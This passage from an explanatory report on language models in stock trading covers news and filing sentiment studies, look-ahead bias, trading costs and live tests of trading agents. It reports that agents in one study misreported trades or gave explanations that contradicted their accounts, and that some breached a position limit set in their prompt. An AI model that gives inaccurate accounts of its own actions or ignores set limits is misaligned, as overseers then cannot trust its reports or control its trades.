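At the filing stage, trading machines could measure only the general tone. The sentence on page 87, that a customer "has elected not to extend its supply agreement beyond March", doesn't contain "loss", "decline" or "termination", so a word list would probably score it as neutral. Even if it had contained a negative word, the score for the whole filing would barely have changed. A typical annual report in Loughran and McDonald's sample has about 20,000 words, of which about 278 are on their negative list. One more would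 raise the share from 1.390 to 1.395 percent.

This was a missed opportunity, because traders have more time to act on a filing than on a headline. Loughran and McDonald found the link between tone and returns only when they included at least the first few days after the filing, and suggested that investors need time to absorb such long documents. A program that understood the note on page 87 could have taken longer than 0.3 seconds to react.

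When Brackwell's customer advertised for engineers to build its own pumps, a service that searched for company names would not have linked the advert to Brackwell, because the advert did not mention Brackwell.

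## What do language models add, and do the measured gains hold up?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text. Given the note on page 87 of Brackwell's filing, a good one can work out that 30 percent of sales may disappear after March, even though the sentence contains no word that a list would count as negative. But better reading earns money only if the share price has yet to react fully and the remaining movement is worth more than the cost of trading on it. Tests on past news are also less reliable for language models than for word lists, because a model may have learned during training what happened next.

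### From a headline to an order

The simplest method is to ask the model a question. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and gave it one headline at a time. It had to answer "YES" if the headline was good for the company's share price in the short term, "NO" if it was bad and "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain, and explain its answer in a sentence. They scored the answers 1, −1 and 0 respectively. A headline such as "Brackwell Pumps loses biggest customer" would presumably get −1.

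Other researchers skip the question and use the numbers inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, used a model that produces 4,096 numbers for each word or part of a word, and averaged them over each article. These numbers depend on context, so "Brackwell sues Harlow" and "Harlow sues Brackwell" no longer look the same to a trading program. A regression on past articles and returns can then give each number a weight:

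predicted return = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

Here the x's are the article's numbers and the b's are the weights. With thousands of weights, some would fit past returns purely by coincidence. Ridge regression reduces this problem by choosing the weights that minimise

sum of squared forecasting errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ pulls all the weights towards zero, so a number needs more evidence behind it before it affects the forecast.

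Either method gives each company a score. The trader buys shares in the top-ranked companies and sells those of the bottom-ranked companies short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later. Suppose she puts $10,000 into each side, and during the day the shares she bought rise by 0.6 percent while those she sold short rise by 0.4 percent. She gains $60 and loses $40, which leaves $20, or 20 basis points of $10,000. If the whole market moved, it would affect both sides about equally, so the $20 mostly reflects how well the scores separated good news from bad.

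Researchers usually report the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the return's typical variation and scaled to a year. A high ratio means profits were steady relative to their size, but they may still be small. The best of 132 conventional trading signals that Didisheim and colleagues examined had a ratio of 1.4 between 1996 and 2022.

### Context within a sentence

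In December 2023 a headline read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". A commercial sentiment tool rated this as good news for Humana, with a score of 0.65. GPT-4 rated it as bad, because Humana's shareholders had lost the premium that a buyer might have paid them. To get this right, a program needs to work out that Humana was the takeover target and that the good news, the stock buyback, was about Cigna.

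Lopez-Lira and Tang tested GPT-4 on about 159,000 headlines concerning 4,123 US companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. They used a version whose training data ended in September 2021. For news released overnight, they first measured the price change from the previous close to the morning's opening. Shares whose headlines GPT-4 scored as good rose by 1.27 percent on average, and shares whose headlines it scored as bad fell by 1.79 percent. A portfolio that bought the first group and shorted the second would have made money on 93.3 percent of days.

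This is strong evidence that GPT-4 could predict how investors would react to a headline. However, a trader who waited for the headline and bought at the opening would have missed that movement. From the opening to the close, the portfolio gained another 0.34 percent a day on average, a ninth of the first reaction, and it made money on 58 percent of days. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.97 before costs, which implies that daily returns typically varied by about 1.8 percentage points around the average, so a losing week would not have been unusual.

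The short side earned 26 of the 34 basis points, and the effect was several times stronger in small companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute both results to the difficulty of correcting prices. Short selling is expensive and restricted, and few large investors bother with small companies. When they put GPT-4's scores and RavenPack's sentiment scores into the same regression, only GPT-4's predicted the later movement, so at least in this sample the language model extracted information that the older service missed.

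Smaller and older models did worse on the same overnight headlines. The Sharpe ratio was 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and 1.26 for DistilBART-MNLI, while GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT lost money. FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, judged the market's first reaction correctly on 90 percent of days, but its Sharpe ratio afterwards was also negative. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, and developers have since replaced it several times. A current model would probably misread fewer headlines, but that would help a trader only if other investors were still slow to react to them.

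### What a question leaves out

A prompt returns only what the researcher thought to ask about. *Expected Returns and Large Language Models* (Kelly, Xiu and Chen, 2024) compares prompting to fishing with a rod and embeddings to fishing with a net. Kelly, Xiu and Chen applied embeddings to Thomson Reuters news about individual companies. They found that larger models predicted returns better than smaller ones and that a combination of many models did best. The news covered 16 national markets in 13 languages, according to *Discussion* (Li, 2024), a set of comments on the paper. Li puts the Sharpe ratio at around 1.5 after daily trading costs of 10 basis points for large companies and 20 for small ones.

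Li also questioned how much of this a trader could have earned. The test measured returns from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., and if most of the gain came in the first minute, when trading is difficult, the real profit would be much smaller. Li also wanted a comparison with a much simpler rule, which Li helped invent, that ignores the text and buys shares that rose when news about them came out. That rule earned 25 to 34 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, depending on how the portfolio was weighted. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the profit depends on reading the text, since the price reaction already reflects how other people interpreted the article.

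Prompting has the practical advantage of needing no training examples. Lopez-Lira and Tang had about 106,000 observations for overnight news but only 26,000 for news released during the trading day. A regression on embeddings had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on the overnight news and 1.71 on the daytime news, where GPT-4's plain answers reached 2.63. Didisheim and colleagues list Kelly, Xiu and Chen's paper as published in the *Review of Financial Studies* and Lopez-Lira and Tang's as forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, so both have been through academic review.

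### Filings, and what changed since the last one

The evidence that language models can analyse annual reports is mixed. The best-known positive result comes from *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev. They gave GPT-4 balance sheets and income statements in a standard format, without company names or dates, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. When they told the model to work through the usual steps of an analysis, such as calculating ratios and looking for trends, it was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for human analysts.

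*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce this result. In its sample, GPT's forecasts of earnings per share implied the right direction in 49.3 percent of cases, and its answers to a direct question about the direction were right in 47.7 percent. Analysts were right in 71.1 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent in the earlier test. That gap suggests that the two tests posed quite different tasks, so the second does not simply refute the first. The paper mentions differences in the sample, the period and the wording of the task, as well as the possibility that GPT-4 had memorized some of the outcomes. An investor would be unwise to rely on the 60 percent figure until somebody else reproduces it.

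Language models also handle price series badly. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked models to forecast returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models predicted that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. A trader would do better to use language models for text and ordinary statistics for price histories.

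A filing is more informative when compared with last year's. Most of Brackwell's report repeats the previous one, and the sentence about the lost customer stands out only because it is new. "Lazy Prices", a 2020 paper by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, showed the value of such comparisons. According to a summary by Advisor Perspectives (2026), companies that meaningfully changed the text of their annual reports had worse returns over the next six months, which suggests that investors were not reading carefully. Simple measures of similarity can detect these changes without a language model. A language model could also interpret them, and so distinguish a lost customer from a new law firm's preferred wording.

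Didisheim and colleagues used a related idea on 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. Much of what journalists write about a company is predictable. An article about a company with large debts will often mention its credit rating, for example. They therefore used 132 characteristics of each company, such as its size and profitability, to predict the embedding of its news, and kept only the part they could not predict:

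pure news = actual embedding − embedding predicted from the company's characteristics

The characteristics explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the embeddings, yet removing that part raised the Sharpe ratio of a monthly trading strategy from 1.1 to 3.1. The average return fell from 5.3 to 4.8 percent a year for each dollar of positions, but its volatility fell by 70 percent. The portfolio based on the raw articles had been exposed to well-known bets, such as on cheap or fast-rising shares, which rose and fell together.

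The Sharpe ratio of 3.1 is less spectacular than it sounds because the return is 4.8 percent. Didisheim and colleagues also report a return of about 30 percent a year after scaling the portfolio to a volatility of 10 percent. To earn that, an investor would need roughly six dollars of positions for every dollar invested, and would have to borrow on terms that make this worthwhile.

They also tried subtracting the previous month's news, on the theory that only this month's surprises should matter, but the results got worse. Investors were evidently still absorbing last month's articles, so subtracting them removed information not yet in the price. The predictive power remained statistically significant for at least a year and a half.

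The two large news studies disagree on which news investors are slow to react to. Lopez-Lira and Tang found almost no further price movement after earnings reports and clinical trial results, but significant movement after reports of insiders' share dealings, dividends and healthcare conferences. Didisheim and colleagues found that prices kept drifting after news full of figures, including companies' own earnings forecasts, and after bad news such as product recalls. They measured reactions over months instead of a day, so prices might stop moving by the afternoon after an earnings report and still drift over the following quarter. Both studies found that prices take longer to reflect bad news, as Tetlock and colleagues had found with word counts in 2008.

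### Research without a set question

At the start of the information chain, Brackwell's customer advertises for engineers to build its own pumps. Nobody has asked whether this matters to Brackwell, so a model would have to identify the possible connection itself, find out who supplies the customer's pumps now, and estimate what losing the contract would cost Brackwell.

Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, offer some evidence that models can combine facts from many sources. They treat a finished model as a summary of all the public text it was trained on. The information such models had absorbed by the end of their training was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured. The returns came after the training text, so it could not have included them. However, the association does not identify which facts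 the models combined, and a general bias toward the kind of company that happened to do well could also produce it.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model looks for its own information. Since April 2025, an agent has rated the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, every day. The paper reports that the ratings predict returns. Because the agent rates companies in real time, it cannot use later information, but the period is short and nobody can rerun the test.

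Automated research also worsens an old statistical problem: when many predictors are tested, some pass by luck. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* describes a process that searched accounting data for more than 30,000 possible predictors of share returns and kept 95 that passed a strict set of tests. A language model then wrote hundreds of complete academic papers about them. If none of the 30,000 had any real predictive power, about 1,500 would still pass a single test at the usual 5 percent level, which is why the stricter tests are needed. The written explanations give no extra protection, because a model can produce a plausible economic story for a coincidence as easily as for a real effect.

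### Did the model already know the answer?

A backtest, which tests a trading rule on past data, has look-ahead bias if it uses knowledge that was not available on the date being tested. Suppose a researcher takes a model trained on text up to 2023 and shows it a headline from February 2020, "Brackwell expects limited effect from new virus". A careful reader at the time might have found this mildly reassuring. But the model has been trained on thousands of articles about the lockdowns that followed, so it may answer "NO" because of events no trader could have known about.

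Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa showed in 2024 that a language model can use its knowledge of later events when analysing older text. When they gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from the autumn of 2019 and asked what risks the companies faced, some of the answers mentioned Covid-19. In 2025, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu asked models for specific figures, such as the level of a share index on a given day. Models could often recall exact values from the period covered by their training data, and telling them to ignore what they knew about events after a certain date did not reliably stop them from using it.

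In a backtest, this kind of memory looks just like skill. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the measured accuracy combines economic reasoning with recall, and that the forecast alone does not show how much each contributes.

One remedy for look-ahead bias is to hide the company's identity. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, removed names and other identifying details from headlines and gave them to GPT-3.5. If the model had been benefiting from its memory, the results within its training period should have got worse, but they improved. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company distracted it from the headline, and that this harm outweighed any benefit from remembering the future. For example, a model trained on thousands of favourable articles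 about a famous company might give too little weight to a bad headline about it. Distraction can also affect live trading, where look-ahead bias is impossible, so hiding names may help there too.

That result applies to one rather weak model and to short headlines. In a longer text, other details can identify the company. "An industrial pump maker that lost a customer worth 30 percent of its sales" would identify Brackwell to anyone who had read the news, and a larger model is more likely to have memorized that news.

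A cleaner remedy is to test a model only on news from after the end of its training, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did. The drawback is that these periods are short. The margin of error of a Sharpe ratio shrinks slowly, roughly as

standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(years of data)

With one year of data, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 could easily have a measured ratio of 0 or 2. Lopez-Lira and Tang had 32 months of data, which gives a standard error of about 0.6. Their ratio of 2.97 before costs is nearly five standard errors above zero, but a much smaller ratio would have been hard to distinguish from zero.

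Researchers who want longer tests have to train their own models on text that ends at a given date, with another model for each later year. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents one such series. A portfolio based on the models' reading of news earned an average of 28.3 basis points with properly dated models and 33.0 with versions trained on later text. For another series, PIT-4B, the figures were 29.6 and 32.7. Access to later text therefore inflated these returns by 10 to 17 percent. The increase was 64 percent, from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points, for a version of PIT-4B that had extra training to follow instructions.

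Didisheim and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with embeddings and found no inflation in performance. Their strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 with dated models and 1.61 with a model trained on text up to 2022. They suggest that embeddings are less exposed because the forecast comes from a separate regression on the embeddings, fitted only to past returns, rather than from the language model itself.

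This is reassuring, but it covers only a small model with 1.5 billion adjustable values, or parameters. The headline ratio of 3.1 comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the paper's highest, 4.1, from one with 405 billion. Both were trained on text from after much of the test period. Larger models interpret text better, but they also recall more of their training data. Didisheim and colleagues treat the results with dated models as a lower bound because those models are weaker readers, and a dated model with much more training did raise the ratio from 1.6 to 1.9 for 2014 to 2022. Even so, only the ratios from 1.6 to 1.9 avoid the recall problem by design, and they still exceed the 1.4 of the best conventional signal.

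Using a model trained only on text available at the time does not remove all hindsight from a backtest, because no one could have run even a small modern language model in 1998. A backtest over those years shows that prices were slow to reflect the news, but no investor could have earned the profit.

### Four trades a day

A long-short strategy that changes its positions daily makes four trades a day. It buys the good-news shares and sells the bad-news shares short in the morning, then sells the first group and buys back the second by the evening. In the earlier example, the trader made $20 a day on $10,000 per side. If each trade costs 5 basis points, or $5, the four trades cost $20 and she keeps nothing. If each trade costs 3 basis points, the four cost $12 and she keeps $8.

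| Cost of each trade (basis points) | Cost of four trades | Left from a signal worth 20 | Left from a signal worth 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 7.33 | 29.3 | −9.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 40 | −20 | −6 |

Eight basis points a day add up to about 20 percent over the 252 trading days of a year, so a difference of two hundredths of a percent in the cost of a trade is enough to make a very profitable strategy not worth running. The last column uses the 34 basis points that Lopez-Lira and Tang found for overnight news. If each trade costs 7.33 basis points, the average Beason and Wahal measured for institutions' orders, trading costs take up most of that gain. The real cost could easily be higher, because the signal was strongest in small companies, whose shares are more expensive to trade, and because a short seller also pays to borrow shares.

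Lopez-Lira and Tang's own calculations fit this arithmetic. They state costs per round trip, meaning a purchase and a sale together. Without costs, their strategy returned around 700 percent over the whole period. It returned over 300 percent at 5 basis points per round trip and over 100 percent at 10, and it lost money at 20. They also tried replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day. This cut trading by about three quarters but only raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.29 to 1.34 at 10 basis points, presumably because the portfolio then held many positions based on old news.

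Early reports were more optimistic. According to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, an interview with Lopez-Lira, the strategy worked surprisingly well even with trading costs of 25 basis points. The current version of Lopez-Lira and Tang's paper covers a longer period, and costs of 20 basis points are enough to make the strategy unprofitable. *Sentiment trading with large language models* (2024) claimed a gain of 355 percent with an older model called OPT, and a Sharpe ratio of 3.05 after costs of 10 basis points. Its test ended in July 2023, before the weakest months in Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample. *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China* (2024) reports returns of 35 to 67 percent a year from Chinese news, depending on the model, but a strategy that trades often could lose much of that to costs.

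Slower strategies depend less on low trading costs. Didisheim and colleagues' monthly portfolio replaced 75 percent of its positions each month, selling 75 cents of shares and buying another 75 cents for every dollar held. At their assumed cost of 10 basis points per dollar traded, this trading costs 1.8 percent a year, over a third of the 4.8 percent return. Averaging the news over six months instead of one reduced trading considerably and left the Sharpe ratio before costs near 3. They found that this version still did better after costs than any of the conventional signals.

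### Longer tests and shrinking profits

A simpler test is to run a strategy on more shares for more years, and some published strategies fail it. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a program for testing trading strategies that use news and filings alongside traditional rules. One of the earlier studies it re-examined had covered only the eight months from October 2022 to June 2023. Luck can decide the outcome over such a short period and with only a few famous companies. In one set of results, a trading system called FinMem gained 35 percent on one share and lost between 18 and 48 percent on three others.

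FINSABER extended the tests to about two decades and more than 100 companies, including some that later disappeared from the market, and the advantage of the language model strategies shrank markedly. They tended to be too cautious when the market was rising and to take too much risk when it was falling. This is a good reason to ignore any claim based on five well-known shares and a few months. The result does not contradict the studies that rank thousands of companies against each other, because the systems FINSABER tested decide when to hold a particular share.

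Profits also seem to fade with time. The yearly Sharpe ratios of Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy, before costs, fell throughout their sample:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

They say this happened because more investors began to use language models. If only one trader understands the Brackwell headline at once, she can sell at close to $41 while the price drifts down to $36, but if a hundred traders do, the price drops before most of them can sell. In the i3 Invest interview, Lopez-Lira said that the basic version of the strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might still work in less efficient markets.

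The timing only partly fits this explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the ratio had already dropped a long way by the end of that year. The first and last periods are also so short that the standard errors of their ratios are about 2 and 1.5, so luck could have affected both ratios a good deal. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive.

Didisheim and colleagues found a similar decline over a longer period. Their ratio, measured over five-year periods, peaked near 4.5 and fell gradually to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when BERT and other early language models came into use. They think asset managers' use of such models probably caused the decline. Their data end in December 2022, so they don't cover the period after capable models became available to everyone. Given this decline and the results from dated models, a fund starting today should probably expect a ratio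 considerably below 3.1. It is doubtful that daily trading on headlines is still profitable, except for firms with very low costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang give market makers as an example.

An investor who was going to trade anyway doesn't face the same hurdle, because a better decision need not add any trades. Alpha Architect describes a test on momentum investing, the practice of buying shares that have recently risen. The researchers asked a small version of ChatGPT whether recent news supported a further rise, and used the answers to choose among the shares and set their weights. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.69 between October 2019 and March 2025. The gain is modest and probably overstated, because the researchers had picked the best of 512 settings using data up to the end of 2023. They kept the last 15 months, which came after the model's training ended, for a separate test.

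The pension fund buying 7,000 Brackwell shares is in a similar position. A language model that read the headline could have paused the fund's order until noon, while the price fell from $41 to $36. If the fund would otherwise have paid an average of $38.50, the pause would have saved it $2.50 a share, or $17,500. A false alarm would cost the fund only the change in price during the pause.

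## Can a language model trade successfully on its own?

A language model that can only pause the pension fund's order does limited damage when it is wrong, because a person has already chosen the shares and the amount. A trading agent, which is a language model connected to data and a brokerage account, can place orders itself. Several groups have let such agents trade in live markets since 2025. None of their tests has shown that an agent can beat the market through skill, but the tests were too short to show that it can't, and developers have since replaced many of the models.

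### The agent's cycle

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, gave each agent a simulated account of $10,000 and started a new round of decisions every four hours. If Brackwell were on the list of permitted shares, a round might go like this:

1. **Gather data.** The agent requests its cash and holdings, current and past prices, and its own recent decisions. It then searches the news and finds the headline about Brackwell's biggest customer.
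2. **Reason.** The model writes out what this means for the 30 Brackwell shares in the account, and may run a short calculation.
3. **Choose positions.** It settles on selling all 30 shares and keeping the cash.
4. **Send orders.** It calls a trading tool with the name of the share and the amount, and ordinary software carries out the order.
5. **Review.** The result comes back as text. The agent can check its account, look for more information or trade again before it ends the round.

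The holdings carry over to the next round. A program called the framework or harness supplies the model with data, stores its past decisions and passes on its orders. Some frameworks use a single copy of the model to make decisions, while others assign several copies the roles of analyst, critic and manager.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the review step led Gemini 3.1 Pro to repeat a trade several times. The model checked its account after placing the trade, but the simulator was slow to update and still showed the old holdings. The model concluded that the trade was delayed and sent it again, repeatedly. The researchers blamed the simulator, fixed it and discarded the run. A repeated execution throttle could have stopped this loop, as it could have stopped Knight's in 2012.

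### Why researchers test agents live

A language model can do well in a backtest by recalling what happened in the test period, and newer models still recall a lot. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training ended, its guesses had no statistically clear connection with what happened.

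Wang also shows how a small error in dating the news can make a losing trading rule look profitable. A simple rule bought shares after headlines about good results and sold them short after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade, because a headline from 4:05 p.m. counted as known at the 4 p.m. close. With the correct times, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

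A live test avoids both errors, since neither the model nor the researcher has tomorrow's prices or news. But researchers can't rerun the same days to see whether the winner would win again, or to test a model released next year. Most live tests also use simulated money, so their trades don't move prices. That makes little difference for a $10,000 account trading Nvidia, but a large fund making the same trades in the shares of small companies would move the prices against itself.

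### What the live tests found

Two research groups ran simulated tests in the late summer of 2025. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide their money among shares in 15 large US companies and cash. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which combined five models with four frameworks and let them trade two cryptocurrencies and shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin.

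The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena's round on US technology shares, in which eight models each entered four competitions with different instructions.

| Test | Period | Models | Money | Agents' returns | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | 21, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simulated | 1.8% to 6.3% | No index in the table of results |
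| Qian and colleagues, Tesla | August and September 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Simulated | −38.7% to 40.8% | Holding the share: 46.9% |
| Qian and colleagues, BioMarin | Same | Same | Simulated | −13.9% to 23.7% | Holding the share: −6.9% |
| Alpha Arena, shares | Two weeks to early December 2025 | 8, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.20 | $10,000 per competition | 6 of 32 results in profit, about a third of all the money lost | No index reported |
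| Zhao and colleagues, shares and cryptocurrencies | 13 April to 13 May 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max | $10,000, simulated | −2.1% to 7.8% | Buying and holding also made money |

All 21 models in Yu and colleagues' test made money on shares. But they could only own shares or cash, so a general rise in the 15 shares in the test would have helped them all. Seventeen of the models lost money on Polymarket, where people bet on the outcome of events such as elections. GPT-4.1 had the largest gain in shares, 6.3 percent, but lost 34 percent on Polymarket.

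Qian and colleagues conclude that agents can "consistently outperform" buying and holding. Their own results for Tesla contradict this, because no agent matched that strategy. Many agents did beat it on BioMarin, whose share price fell. Their formula for daily returns also leaves out trading costs.

Their other main conclusion is that the framework mattered more than the model, but the evidence for this is mixed. The HedgeFundAgent framework lost 29.15 percent on Tesla and gained 23.70 percent on BioMarin with each of the five models, so the choice of model evidently had no effect on its trades. With TradeAgent, however, changing the model moved the Tesla result from a loss of 39 percent to a gain of 22 percent. The framework can clearly matter a great deal, but two shares over two months are not enough to show that it matters more than the model.

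Alpha Arena's results in shares were much worse. Grok 4.20 made money in all four competitions and gained 12 percent on average, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, that ForkLog reproduced in *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. That leaves the other seven models with only two profits in 28 results. If all the accounts together lost a third, those seven models lost about 40 percent on average.

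One likely cause is overtrading. In the competition where Grok 4.20 did best, it placed 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 with the same instructions. If each trade was worth $5,000 and cost 3 basis points, or $1.50, trading costs would have been $237 for Grok and $2,127 for Qwen, a fifth of Qwen's starting money. One of the four competitions also required high leverage (trading with borrowed money), which multiplies losses.

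An earlier round in October and November 2025 used real money, but the models traded cryptocurrencies. Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 and let them trade with "zero human intervention", according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four models lost between $3,081 and $6,267 each, while DeepSeek gained $489 and Qwen3-Max gained $2,232. The six models together lost 28 percent. They received only numerical data, with no news, and Azhang admitted that language models don't handle such data well. The round therefore provides little evidence of whether they can profit from reading.

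### Why 50 days can't separate skill from luck

Suppose that an agent's daily return typically varies by 1 percent around its average. After 50 days, the standard error of the average is

1% ÷ √50 ≈ 0.14 percentage points a day

With 252 trading days in a year, that comes to a standard error of roughly 35 percentage points a year. The usual margin of error is two standard errors, or about 70 points in each direction. An agent with a true average return of 10 percent a year might therefore appear to earn 80 percent or lose 60 percent.

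A longer test reduces the uncertainty only slowly. At this volatility, the standard error is about 16 percent a year after one year of trading, 8 percent after four years and 5 percent after ten, so it would take about ten years to tell a true return of 10 percent a year from zero.

Comparing the agent with an index removes the movements they share. If the gap between the two typically varies by 0.4 percent a day, the standard error after 50 days falls sharply, to about 14 percent a year. That is still too large to reliably detect an advantage of 10 percent a year, which would be an excellent result for any fund.

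Another problem with testing many models at once is that one will come first even if they are all equally good. Wang repeated runs of the same model on the same days, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which of several likely answers the model gives. Two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of Yu and colleagues' 21 models were only 4.5 points apart. Wang's runs covered most of a year, so they had more time to diverge, but the comparison suggests that much of the ranking could be chance.

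A contest's end date can also determine which models look good. On 27 October 2025, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money in Alpha Arena, according to Protos. When the round closed about a week later, Qwen3-Max was up 22 percent and DeepSeek 5 percent. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the models kept overtaking each other throughout the month.

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out random guessing in a different way, by recalculating each agent's return as if it had held its portfolio from several days earlier. If an agent responds usefully to news, old decisions should do worse. In general they did, but for shares a delay of two days very slightly improved the average return. The agents may have had some useful information about shares, but apparently they didn't need to act on it quickly.

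### Skill or a rising market?

An agent that holds shares while the market rises will make money however badly it chooses them. Wang therefore split each agent's return into parts, in a backtest that showed headlines only after their publication time:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The b's measure how strongly the agent's portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. An investor could get the same exposure cheaply through index funds. Alpha is the average return that remains, the part that could reflect skill.

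Wang tested six models on 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the four exposures accounted for 78 percent of the return in the median run. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any agent. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random company in the same industry. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

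The agents used the news, buying the companies with the most positive headlines, but those headlines had practically no relationship with returns over the next five days. When Wang removed the headlines or swapped in another company's, the two models he tried earned just as much. This fits Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that prices reacted slowly to headlines mainly at small companies. Wang's agents traded large companies and decided only once every five trading days, by which time other investors had read the same news.

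This is the most careful study of the question so far, but it is a backtest by a single author. It tested only small or mid-sized models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its margins of error were wide, so an agent could have had some skill even if its results were not statistically significant.

A high return can also come from a part of the system that isn't a language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5 percent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. The system behind the account combines language models with a rule that buys shares that have recently done well. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the models' reports, so the gain isn't evidence that a language model can pick shares. The account also fell further from its peak than the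 index fund did.

### Can an agent follow a plan?

An agent that picks shares poorly could still be useful if it reliably carried out a person's strategy. Wang found good evidence for this by telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 percent in cash when markets looked uncertain or dangerous. In all six pairs of runs, the model held less in shares with the rule than without it, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its portfolio's worst fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

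The models in Zhao and colleagues' test had more trouble with rules that require arithmetic. One rule limited any single asset to 15 percent of the account, or $1,500 at the start. An agent that already owns $1,000 of Brackwell might buy another $800, which looks well within the limit, and end up with $1,800. GPT-5.4 broke this rule 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times, often because they combined existing holdings and new orders incorrectly. The rule was only an instruction in the prompt, whereas a hard block would have rejected those orders.

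An agent's explanation of a trade can also be unreliable. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade Chinese shares in real time and examined 1,070 points at which they traded. At 73 percent of these points, the agent had misreported the trade, lacked evidence for it or contradicted the state of its trading account. Missing evidence was the most common problem. Even the best model had at least one of these problems at 52 percent of its trading points. Someone who supervises an agent by reading its explanations would therefore often be relying on a flawed record.

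### Would a stronger model do better?

The models of 2025 lost money in Alpha Arena, but later ones may do better because many of the causes look fixable. A program can cap the number of trades, and Nof1 plans to let the models search the web and reason for longer in its next season.

So far, however, stronger models have not traded better than weaker ones. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between models' returns in shares and their positions in LMArena, a general ranking based on people's preferences between answers. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, T.J. (2026) gave frontier models 416 recorded situations from real cryptocurrency trading and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. One group of agents in that study lost money trading from June to August 2026 and did worse than comparable human customers of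 the same exchange.

Both results come from comparing models that were available at about the same time, so they might not show a large improvement from one generation to the next. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tests how well ten models predict whether analysts' earnings estimates are too high or too low. Its founder, Doug Clinton, told Business Standard that the models tend to improve with each release, and that ChatGPT was right 68 percent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result until then. As with headlines, though, a correct prediction earns nothing if other investors, using their own models, have already moved the price.

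### What professional investors disclose

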